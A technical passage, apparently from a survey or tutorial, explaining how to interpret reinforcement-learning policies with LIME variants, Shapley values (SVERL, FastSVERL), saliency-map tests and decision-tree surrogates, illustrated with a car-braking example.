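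LIME generates its samples without regard to the kernel width, then weights them by their closeness to the state being explained. When the width is small, that state gets nearly all the weight, and a single point cannot determine a slope. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated these weights for images in *GLIME*. With 20 patches and the default image width of 0.25, a typical sample is missing half its patches and gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A sample missing one patch gets about 10⁻⁷, and only 2 samples in 100,000 are missing at most one. Many versions of LIME also include a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and this penalty dominates the fit when the weights are so small.

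Both groups solve the problem by drawing samples close to the state. Gaudel and colleagues' method, "smoothed LIME", draws samples whose spread equals the chosen width and weights them equally. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the function's rates of change instead of zero. For the car's score, smoothed LIME would return coefficients of +2 and −1 at any small width.

It would not help with the car's action labels, though, where the zero weights are correct because no small change in speed or distance alters the action. Gaudel and colleagues point out the same limit for random forests, whose output is constant over small regions, and suggest a larger width or a rule-based surrogate. Checking the samples distinguishes the two cases. If the policy's outputs vary but the weights are zero, the problem is the sampling. If the outputs are all the same, the neighbourhood has to extend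 to where the action changes.

*STACHE* (2025) offers another approach when only the chosen action is available. It starts from the state being explained and moves outwards through neighbouring states for as long as the policy's action stays the same. The result is a connected region of states rather than a list of weights. For the car, on a grid of speeds and distances, this region would include every braking state, among them 5 m/s with 4 m left. The region shows exactly where the action changes, but in a task with many features it is much harder to read than a few coefficients.

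### Sampling near the decision boundary

LIME's samples may also be centred in the wrong place. According to Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, LIME draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, whichever point is being explained, and relies on closeness weights to make the fit local. Suppose recorded car speeds have a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 3, and the closeness weights follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation. For a car at 10 m/s, the weighted samples then centre on 8 m/s, and the fitted coefficient of speed on the score is 1.6 instead of 2. For a car at 5 m/s, they centre on 5.5 m/s and the coefficient is 1.1 instead of 1, so the two explanations are more alike than they should be.

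Laugel and colleagues saw this effect on an artificial dataset with two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. They used LIME to explain three points near which the true boundary ran in different directions, but LIME's boundaries had similar slopes for all three. Features that matter across the whole dataset had hidden those that matter locally.

One alternative to LIME redefines "local" as near the closest part of the decision boundary. It searches in growing spheres around the explained point until it finds the nearest point with a different label, then draws samples evenly from a small sphere around that second point, so the surrogate learns that part of the boundary. The methods were scored on accuracy near the explained point, where 1 is perfect. Narrowing LIME's width raised its score only from 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset and lowered it from 0.85 to 0.83 on a tennis dataset,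 while the new method scored 0.85 and 0.98.

Sokol and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair because it switched off part of LIME. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into ranges, usually with a quarter of the data in each, and the surrogate's only input for that feature is whether a sample lies in the same range as the explained point. A coefficient then compares being inside this range with being outside it. For the car, it might compare speeds above 7.5 m/s with all lower speeds, but it wouldn't show how much another 0.1 m/s matters. The objection weakens the claim that the new method beats LIME as people normally use it, but not the case for sampling near the boundary when the surrogate uses the numbers directly.

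When a policy returns only action labels, there is a strong case for fitting the linear model around the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the original state. For a car at 10 m/s and 11.5 m, the nearest point on the braking boundary is at about 9.8 m/s and 11.6 m, if 1 m/s counts as much as 1 m. About half the samples within a radius of 0.2 around that point are "brake" and half are "hold". A linear fit to them gives weights of about +3.8 for speed and −1.9 for distance, which is the right ratio. The small neighbourhood around the original state gave no useful weights.

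The nearest boundary point depends on the distance measure. Dividing each feature by its full range, 10 m/s for speed and 50 m for distance, moves that point to about 9.97 m/s and 11.93 m. The search now changes mainly distance, because 1 m of distance counts for much less than before. The explanation hardly changes, since the car's boundary is nearly straight here. On a sharply bent boundary, the two measures could lead to different sections of the boundary and different explanations.

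When the policy has more than two actions to choose from, the nearest boundary may also separate the chosen action from one the user did not ask about. A driver may want to know why the car braked instead of steering around an obstacle, while the nearest boundary separates braking from holding speed. The search should then continue until it finds a state in which the policy chooses the action the user asked about.

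### Samples that could never occur

LIME normally changes each feature independently, which can produce impossible states. Suppose the car's network also observes d/v, the time to reach the line at the current speed. At 10 m/s with 11.5 m left, this is 1.15 s. Independent changes might combine the same speed and distance with a time of 2 s. Training included no such inputs, so the network's output for them may be unrelated to its behaviour on the road, but it still affects the fitted weights.

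Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, for a trained agent that divides a radar's time between scanning for new targets and tracking up to five known ones. The agent's state has 16 numbers, including each target's position and its tracking cost, a measure of the uncertainty about that position. Tracking cost rises with distance because distant targets are harder to track, but plain LIME can generate a nearby target with the cost of a distant one. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the five costs from the other 11 numbers. Their version of LIME, DL-LIME, changes only those 11 and fills in the predicted costs.

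With 10,000 samples per explanation, the average difference between the surrogate's actions and the agent's fell modestly, from 2.27 with plain LIME to 1.95 with DL-LIME. An action here is a tracking time between 0 and 2.5 seconds per target, so if the error is also in seconds, even the better surrogate matches the agent poorly. When the surrogates controlled the radar, DL-LIME scored slightly higher than the original agent (44,900 against 43,900), but that does not make it a more faithful explanation. Its weights are at least plausible. A target's previous tracking cost had the largest influence on the time it was given, and the costs of the other targets also mattered, as one would expect when they all share the same time.

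One could instead use only states the agent has visited, as Qian and colleagues do with ReShap. They argue that geometric closeness is unworkable for modeling a policy with many actions. Visited states are always possible, but they may not be informative. On the car's run from 50.5 m, speed and distance fall together during braking, and the score is 0.5 at all 20 braking decisions. A linear model fitted to the score in these states would give both features a weight of zero. To separate their effects, the data must include cars that arrive at different speeds and begin braking at different distances.

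### Different weights on every run

Because the samples are random, two runs of LIME on the same state can give different explanations. Suppose a user explains the car's action labels at 10 m/s and 11.5 m with 100 samples and a spread of 0.1. On average, only about one sample is "hold". Around 30% of runs contain none and give both features zero weight. In the rest, the weights depend on where one or two "hold" samples fell. Mern and colleagues likewise say that when LIME is applied to policies, small variations in the samples can produce drastically different linear functions.

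In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much repeated explanations of the same case differ. They first used a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. They explained one case 100 times, with 1,000 samples each time, and asked for the five most important features. Only three features were consistently among the five. Results were worse for a network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 quantities, or 600 inputs. For two randomly chosen patients, they compared the single top feature across 20 runs. The average overlap was 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for the other, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

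Their remedy is "stabilized LIME", which shares its abbreviation with smoothed LIME but works differently. Before adding each feature, the procedure compares the two best candidates and tests whether the gap between them is large enough to reappear with fresh samples. If not, it draws more samples. When the test statistic is half the required value, the number of samples has to quadruple. With up to 100,000 samples, the overlap for the top feature in the sepsis model rose to 1 for both patients. They still warn that a linear model with a few features may be unsuitable for a network that processes a history of readings, and the same warning applies to agents with memory.

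Using more samples reduces random variation, but it can also be removed entirely. DLIME, a method described in *OptiLIME* (2020), uses existing training data near the explained point instead of new samples. Its results are repeatable, but the approximation may be bad where data are sparse. For an agent, sparse regions include near-misses and other rare situations, which are often the ones people want explained. Fixing the random seed also gives the same answer every time, but that answer is no more accurate than one from any other seed.

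Stability alone is therefore a weak test. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared LIME variants on eight datasets. They scored stability up to a maximum of 1 and measured fidelity by R², the share of the original model's variation that the surrogate reproduces. On California house prices, DLIME had a stability of 1.000 but the lowest fidelity of all the variants, 0.26. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues also warn against treating LIME's problems separately, because improving locality or stability can make the method slower.

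### Small trees instead of linear models

If the original model is highly nonlinear within the neighbourhood, no choice of samples will make a linear surrogate accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this in 2016 and suggested reporting the surrogate's error on its samples, which shows users when to distrust it and can help them choose a different type of surrogate. In *FAT Forensics*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019) describe how to sample so that both classes appear, fit a small decision tree and read off the path for the decision.

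Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested ordinary trees and a softer kind called neural decision trees. They first fit an ordinary tree to the local samples, then replace its yes-or-no tests with gradual transitions and adjust the whole tree to reduce its error. The original model in each case was a neural network with four hidden layers. These are some of the fidelity scores:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
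|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Ordinary trees beat linear models on six of the eight datasets and clearly lost on the other two. This is consistent with the car example, where a linear model suits the braking boundary near 10 m/s better than a tree because the boundary is almost a straight diagonal line. A tree is better when the policy has a real threshold, such as a speed above which it always brakes.

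Neural decision trees had the best fidelity of the three on seven datasets, but their explanations varied more between runs. On images of handwritten digits, their stability was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for linear models. The trees are also harder to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a user can still trace a path through the tree, but with gradual tests several paths may contribute to the output, so one path no longer fully explains it. All these experiments used ordinary prediction tasks, so it is not yet known whether the gains carry over to policies.

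Fitting a new surrogate for each decision also takes time. In the radar study, plain LIME took 0.42 s per decision and DL-LIME 1.70 s, while the car makes a new decision every 0.1 s. Both methods are fast enough for an inspector who studies a few decisions afterwards, but too slow for a live display. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, wanted explanations in real time, so they fitted a single tree in advance, with linear models in its leaves.

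## Measuring how much each feature influences the policy

The weights of a linear surrogate describe how the action changes when features change slightly near one state. Another way to explain an action is to divide the credit for it among the features. If a car brakes at 10 m/s with 12 m left, some of the credit goes to the speed and some to the distance. Each feature's share is called its feature attribution. The Shapley value is the attribution with the firmest mathematical basis, but for policies it depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook.

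### How Shapley values divide credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. Let F be the set of n players and let w(C) be what a coalition C of them achieves together. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [w(C ∪ {i}) − w(C)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions C that do not include i. The second bracket is the gain when i joins C. The factorials count the orders in which the players could arrive, so φᵢ is player i's average gain over all orders.

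Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together, but none can alone. In whatever order the parties join, the second one secures the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

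- Efficiency: the players' values add up to w(F) − w(∅), the full difference between everyone taking part and nobody taking part.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's values add up too.
- Symmetry: two players who bring the same gain to every coalition get the same value.
- Nullity: a player who never brings any gain gets zero.

Without nullity, an equal split among all players would also qualify.

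Shapley values can explain a policy if we treat the features of a state as the players and define w(C) as the probability that the agent takes a given action when it observes only the features in C. Each feature's value is then its share of the difference between the action's probability in this state and the action's probability when all features are hidden.

### What the policy does when a feature is hidden

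A trained network needs a number for every input, so w(C) is undefined until we choose how to handle the hidden inputs. We could enter a placeholder such as −1, but a network trained without the placeholder has not learned to treat it as "unknown". We could also train a new agent that receives fewer features. Beechey and colleagues object that its training may not converge, and that the new agent solves a different problem and may behave quite differently from the original.

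The two usual answers leave the policy alone and average its outputs. The conditional method averages over the visited states that agree with the known features:

w(C) = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

Here s_C stands for the known feature values and p for how often each state is visited. The marginal method keeps the known values and fills in the hidden ones from a randomly chosen visited state. It treats the hidden features as independent of the known ones, so the combined values may not form a realistic state.

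Suppose the car is found equally often in four states, written as distance in m and speed in m/s: (50, 10), (30, 10), (12, 10) and (4.5, 5). It holds its speed in the first two and brakes in the others. To explain why it brakes at (12, 10), we need the probability of braking for each coalition:

| Known features | Conditional method | Marginal method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Distance = 12 | 1 | 3/4 |
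| Speed = 10 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders in which to reveal two features, so each Shapley value is the average of two gains. With the conditional method:

- distance: ½[(1 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/3)] = +7/12
- speed: ½[(1/3 − 1/2) + (1 − 1)] = −1/12

With the marginal method:

- distance: ½[(3/4 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/2)] = +3/8
- speed: ½[(1/2 − 1/2) + (1 − 3/4)] = +1/8

Both pairs add up to 1/2, as efficiency requires, but speed has opposite signs in the two methods. In the conditional method, learning that the speed is 10 m/s lowers the probability of braking from 1/2 to 1/3, because a fast car is usually still far from the line. Once the distance is known, speed adds nothing, since only one visited state has 12 m left. The marginal method also queries the policy at (12, 5), where it holds, and at (4.5, 10), where it brakes, although the car is never in either state on its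 normal run. The first query makes speed count in favour of braking, because it shows that a slower car would not yet brake at 12 m.

The values also depend on which states are used. With all 58 states of the car's run instead of four, the conditional values become +0.81 for distance and −0.16 for speed, and the marginal values become +0.49 for distance and +0.16 for speed.

These numbers all mean something different from the weights in a linear surrogate. Near this state, the surrogate's weight for distance is negative because braking becomes less likely as distance increases. The Shapley value of distance is positive, however, because knowing that the distance is 12 m raises the probability of braking above its average.

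### Which kind of average to use

Consider a second policy for the car that brakes whenever the distance is at most 12 m, regardless of speed. It takes the same actions as the first policy in all four states, so the conditional values do not change, and speed still gets −1/12 although the second policy never uses it. The conditional method therefore cannot distinguish two policies that take the same actions in the visited states, however differently they use their inputs. The marginal values become +1/2 for distance and 0 for speed.

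The same thing happens with the car that follows road signs, an example from Beechey and colleagues. One agent reads only a sign's direction and turns at random when the direction is hidden. A second agent can work out the turn from either the direction or the distance on the sign. Direction should get all the credit (0.5) for the first agent and half of it (0.25) for the second. The conditional method gives each feature 0.25 in both cases, because either feature is enough to identify the turn on the route the car follows.

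Beechey and colleagues still prefer the conditional method. They argue that a policy's output is meaningless for a combination of features that can't occur. They think the marginal method's guarantee of zero credit for unused features matters little, because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree. Conditional averaging also produces the policy with the smallest mean squared difference from the original, among all policies that see only the known features.

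For the car, though, a speed of 5 m/s with 12 m left is possible even if unvisited, and the policy's action there is informative. The marginal method is better for an engineer who wants to know whether the network uses the speedometer. The argument against this method is much stronger if the network also observes the time to the line, which must be consistent with the speed and distance. The conditional method is better for learning which observations would help a person predict the agent's next action on its usual route.

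### Separate attributions for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Researchers applied Shapley values to agents for several years before anyone worked out what the results meant. They usually ran the SHAP software package on the policy or on the value function, the network that estimates the return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) pointed out that the package supported only the marginal method and showed that attributions of a value function are easily misinterpreted.

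In their example, an agent starts in one of two squares in the bottom row of a grid and always moves north, through the top row to the goal. Each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top. The Q-value of moving north, averaged over the four squares, is 8.5. When an observer learns that the agent is in the bottom row, the estimate falls to 8, whether or not the column is known. The row coordinate therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5. This value measures how much knowing the row changes the observer's prediction of the return. It doesn't measure how much the agent's own knowledge of the row affects the return, because the agent would move north and get 8 from the bottom row even if it could see nothing.

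The framework that came out of this work is called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). The 2023 paper added attributions for performance, and in the extended version of 2025 Beechey and colleagues define w(C) separately for the three things a person may want explained:

- Behaviour: the probability of the chosen action, averaged with the conditional method.
- Outcome: the expected return if the agent acts on the features in C whenever it is in the explained state, and follows its original policy everywhere else.
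- Prediction: the estimated return, averaged over the visited states that agree with the features in C.

All three can differ for a single action. Suppose some runs begin late, so that (10.5, 10) replaces (12, 10) among the four states. From that state the car has to brake at once, because if it holds for one more step it crosses the line and loses 100. Braking with probability b therefore gives an expected return of −100(1 − b).

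| Known features | Behaviour: probability of braking | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | −50 | 0 |
| Distance = 10.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed = 10 | 1/3 | −66.7 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of distance | +7/12 | +58.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value of speed | −1/12 | −8.3 | 0 |

The predictions are all 0 because the original policy stops in time from each of the four states. An inspector who ran SHAP on the car's value function would therefore find that distance contributes nothing in a state where ignoring it would probably cause a violation.

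Beechey and colleagues also applied SVERL to the puzzle Minesweeper, on a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden mines. In two successive states, one opened square had the largest attribution for both behaviour and outcome. Several squares helped to locate the first mine, but only the number on this one showed where the second was. For predictions, opened squares had positive attributions and unopened squares had negative ones. Even this small version has about 175,000 states, near the limit of what they could calculate exactly.

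### Approximating the values with neural networks

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. Two features have four coalitions, and 36 features have about 69 billion. Each conditional average may also run over every state, so the computation needed for an exact explanation with n features grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two neural networks to avoid this calculation. Their method, FastSVERL, works as follows for behaviour:

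1. Collect states that the agent visits.
2. Hide a random set of features in each state by replacing them with a value that never occurs, and train the first network to predict the policy's action probabilities from the rest.
3. Train the second network to output a Shapley value for every feature, using the first network's estimates of w(C).
4. Shift all the values for a state by the same amount so that they have the correct total.

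The first network can't predict every target exactly, because different states look identical once some features are hidden. Its squared error is smallest when it predicts the average target over those states, which is the conditional w(C). A placeholder can stand in for the hidden features because this network, unlike the policy, is trained on inputs that contain it.

The third step relies on the fact that Shapley values, like LIME's linear surrogates, can be found by weighted linear regression. Here each data point is a coalition, and each input records whether a feature is known. In the car example, knowing only the distance changes the probability of braking by +1/2, and knowing only the speed changes it by −1/6. These add up to 1/3, but the total has to be 1/2. Adding half of the missing 1/6 to each gives +7/12 and −1/12, the values found earlier. FastSVERL's final correction also divides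 the missing amount equally among the features.

Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour averages, the outcome averages and the outcome attributions. Errors in the first network carried over into the second. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the number of training updates grew with the number of states, but extra features made little difference if the number of states stayed the same.

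A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is larger than the contribution of speed in the car example (1/12, or about 0.083). Training in the grid test stopped at a squared error of 0.01, so an attribution of about 0.083 could easily have had the wrong sign there.

The largest version of Mastermind had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training still converged after about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second, roughly as many as with 24 features. Training is therefore feasible at this size, but nobody can compute the exact values needed to check whether the explanations are right. One sample explanation was sensible, in that the last three guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, had the most influence, while the empty rows and a first guess that had become redundant had almost none.

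Beechey and Şimşek also describe a faster version without the first network. Whenever the second network requires a value of w(C), the method samples one visited state that agrees with the known features and uses the policy's action probability there. A single sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small game, this version halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact averages.

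FastSVERL can also learn from data recorded under older versions of a policy, by giving more weight to actions that the current policy is more likely to take. This weighting reduced the error, but training on fresh data still worked better. Continuous states, such as real speeds and distances, are a harder problem because two recorded states almost never share exactly the same value, which leaves little to average over. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the visited states to fill the gaps. They have not yet tested whether their explanations help people.

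### Joining Shapley values to simple surrogates

Shapley values explain one state at a time and do not produce a rule that a person can apply in other states. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, tried to build such a rule from them with a method called SILVER. SILVER computes a vector of Shapley values for each state and groups similar vectors into one cluster per action. It then looks for points midway between two clusters, maps them back to states, and fits a linear function through those states. The project page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, says these linear functions mark the boundaries between actions.

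Mapping Shapley values back to states is difficult because different states can share a vector, and some vectors match no state. With the conditional method, the car's states (50, 10) and (30, 10) have the same vector for braking, with −5/12 for distance and −1/12 for speed. This vector is the centre of their "hold" cluster, and the centre of the "brake" cluster is (+5/12, +1/12). The midpoint between the two centres is (0, 0), and none of the four states has that vector.

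SILVER was also designed for tasks with two actions, where every boundary point lies between those two. With more actions, a point may be close to several clusters. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* therefore labels each boundary state with the action the original policy chooses there. In Ms. Pac-Man, nine actions make 36 pairs of clusters, and the method computed one boundary point for each pair. That left 36 examples, which is very few for fitting surrogates with 16 input features.

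ReShap, the 2026 method of Qian and colleagues, runs the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, records every visited state with the action taken, and fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all of these pairs. It no longer uses boundary points. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features the policy depends on, not to choose the training states or fit the surrogates. The surrogates' performance is therefore evidence about ordinary imitation of a policy and has little bearing on Shapley values.

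The next table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's return. PPO, DQN and A2C are the algorithms used to train the original agents.

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
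| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats action numbers as quantities, although the numbering is arbitrary. It predicts a single number and rounds it to the nearest action, so an output of 6.76 becomes action 7, but action 7 is not actually halfway between actions 6 and 8. Beechey and colleagues had warned in 2023 that averaging discrete actions is meaningless. Logistic regression avoids the problem by computing a separate score for each action, as the linear policy for Mountain Car does, so the table does not show that linear surrogates do badly in general.

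On LunarLander with DQN, the tree agreed with the original policy in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, yet logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's. Qian and colleagues therefore use return as their main measure, which makes sense for a surrogate meant to replace the agent. But if the surrogate is meant to explain the agent, a return twice the original's is a reason to doubt that the two behave alike.

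The table omits the A2C agents for Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner because each took the same action at every step. Any surrogate can copy such an agent perfectly, so a fidelity of 100% is uninformative here. The Shapley values were negligible, as they should be, because w(C) is the same for every coalition when the action never changes. A user who saw only one of these results might blame the explanation method for the near-zero attributions or be impressed by the perfect fidelity. Counting how often the agent takes each action would reveal that training had failed to produce an agent that responds to the game.

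### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

ReShap uses 16 features in place of the Atari agent's actual input, which is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels. That input contains 28,224 numbers, far too many for computing exact Shapley values. Saliency maps are a more common way to explain agents that play from pixels. They colour each part of the screen by how strongly it affects the network's output. Some maps use the output's rate of change with respect to each pixel. Others are made by blurring a small patch, or painting over an object, and measuring how much the output changes.

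*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps. In a pool of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, of which 40 offered an explanation of what the agent had learned and only three came with any further experiment. Some of the claims could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

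Atrey and colleagues proposed that such claims should name the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. They tested three claims of this form on agents trained with A2C, using Toybox, a set of Atari games in which an experimenter can change the underlying state of the game and let it redraw the screen. Moving an object in Toybox creates an ordinary screen, unlike blurring pixels, which creates pictures that the game could never show.

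The first claim concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. Saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location, not just its presence.

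The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used it to tell where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score now and then, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down. Each change lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, so the score did affect its play. But the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern in every case, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency maps were therefore a poor guide to why the agent played as it did.

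The last claim, based on watching the saliency maps, was that enemies become more salient as they get closer because the agent has learned to avoid them. When the researchers moved enemies towards and away from the player, distance had almost no effect on saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 for the five enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their survey supports this well, since hardly anyone had checked the hypotheses they drew from the maps. The experiments are narrower, covering only one training algorithm and two games. The Breakout test also measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels, but only on one side of the screen. Still, their method applies equally to Shapley values. Someone who reads the conditional value of −1/12 as "speed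 discourages the car from braking" can test this by keeping the distance at 12 m and changing the speed. The car brakes at 10 m/s and holds at 5 m/s, which refutes that reading.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

An intervention can test one particular claim. To compare whole explanations, researchers use numerical criteria of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does for a given input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They begin with three:

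- Infidelity: how far the attributions are from predicting the change in output when the input changes. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency: how much the output drops when only the features named in the explanation are kept. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness: how much the output drops when the named features are removed. Higher is better.

The agent from the earlier example can work out its turn from either the direction or the distance on a road sign. The explanation "it followed the direction" gets a perfect score for sufficiency, since the direction alone produces the same turn. It gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, since without the direction the agent uses the distance and turns the same way. Both scores are right, because the direction is enough to produce the turn but not necessary.

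Shanklin and colleagues break down eight criteria into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response to them, and how to combine the results. The first choice alone can reverse a ranking, as the car example shows. We test the two pairs of Shapley values for (12, 10) by requiring that the attributions of the hidden features add up to the drop in the probability of braking that hiding them causes. The table gives the sum of squared errors when distance, speed or both are hidden.

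| Attributions (distance, speed) | Features hidden by the conditional method | Features hidden by the marginal method |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional (+7/12, −1/12) | 0.014 | 0.118 |
| Marginal (+3/8, +1/8) | 0.101 | 0.031 |

Each explanation scores best when the test hides features in the same way as the method that produced it. If a paper introduces an attribution method and evaluates it with a matching test, a higher faithfulness score than other methods is therefore only weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

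Explanations from different attribution methods also often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every property one might reasonably want. Some researchers have concluded that certain faithfulness scores are too unreliable for real use, or that faithfulness may not be a sensible goal for some kinds of network.

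Both 2026 papers defend attributions against this conclusion. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria share the idea that an explanation should make a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but that readers cannot tell from a list of numbers what the claim is. It may be that these features were needed, that they were enough, or that the output would change by a certain amount. Once the purpose of the explanation determines which claim is meant, a score can be meaningful even if another criterion gives a different score.

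Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the main reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either problem on the notice. The Shapley values divide responsibility correctly, but an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs a different ranking.

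Sarpong and Commey's defence is that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that two methods with different assumptions often measure different things. For instance, the conditional and marginal methods are only guaranteed to agree when features are independent. They propose a ten-item checklist so that authors state these assumptions with their results. This defence is modest because it leaves readers to judge whether the assumptions suit their question. Both papers also deal with models that make single predictions. For a policy, authors would also have to state whether the attribution explains behaviour, outcomes or predictions, and which visited states it averages over. A reader could then tell that the car's −1/12 reflects how often fast cars are still far from the line, and would not expect the car to brake later when it is going faster.

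## Fitting a decision tree to the states the agent visits

A decision tree gives an action for every state, whereas a feature attribution explains one action in one state. Fitting a tree to a policy is easy with standard software. It is harder to choose which states to fit it on and to decide which errors matter, because a small tree cannot match the policy in every state.

### Recording a run and splitting it

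The basic procedure is behaviour cloning with a tree as the surrogate. The usual fitting algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). It tries every threshold on every feature, keeps the test that gives the two purest groups of states, and repeats the search within each group. The search is greedy, so it never revises an earlier test. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of states in a group that have action k. The index is 0 when all states in the group have the same action.

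The car's run from 50 m at 10 m/s contains 38 "hold" states and 20 "brake" states, which gives a Gini index of 0.45. Testing whether the distance is at most 12.5 m separates the two actions perfectly and lowers the index to 0. (CART usually puts a threshold midway between two recorded values, here 13 and 12 m.) But testing whether the speed is at most 9.75 m/s does almost as well, with an index of 0.03. This test is wrong only about the first braking decision, when the car is still moving at 10 m/s, so it agrees with the original policy in 57 of 58 states. Yet a car that followed it would never brake, because the tree calls for braking only at lower speeds, which the car in the recorded run reached by braking.

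Runs with cars that arrive at different speeds would rule out the speed test, but one distance test is not enough to fit them. The three-test tree from the first section, which brakes at 12 m above 5 m/s and at 4.5 m otherwise, matches the original policy exactly at 10 and 5 m/s. At 7 m/s, however, it brakes at 12 m while the original policy waits until 6.9 m, so a tree this short is accurate only locally.

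Covering all speeds up to 10 m/s takes many more tests. Suppose the tree must never brake late and never more than 0.625 m early. The true braking point rises from 2 m for a car that has almost stopped to 12 m at 10 m/s. Each step of the tree's staircase can cover at most 0.625 m of that rise, so the tree needs 16 steps, which take 16 distance tests and 15 speed tests.

### Adding the states that the tree reaches

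DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced, corrects the tree with data from its own runs:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the agent and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the original policy in each of these states and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data, then return to step 2.

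Suppose the first tree for the car uses the speed test. On its run, the car passes through 50 states at 10 m/s, from 50 m down to 1 m, and the original policy would brake in the last 12 of them. In the merged data, the speed test is wrong in 13 of 108 states, while the distance test is right in all of them. The next tree brakes at 12 m, so one round corrects the error.

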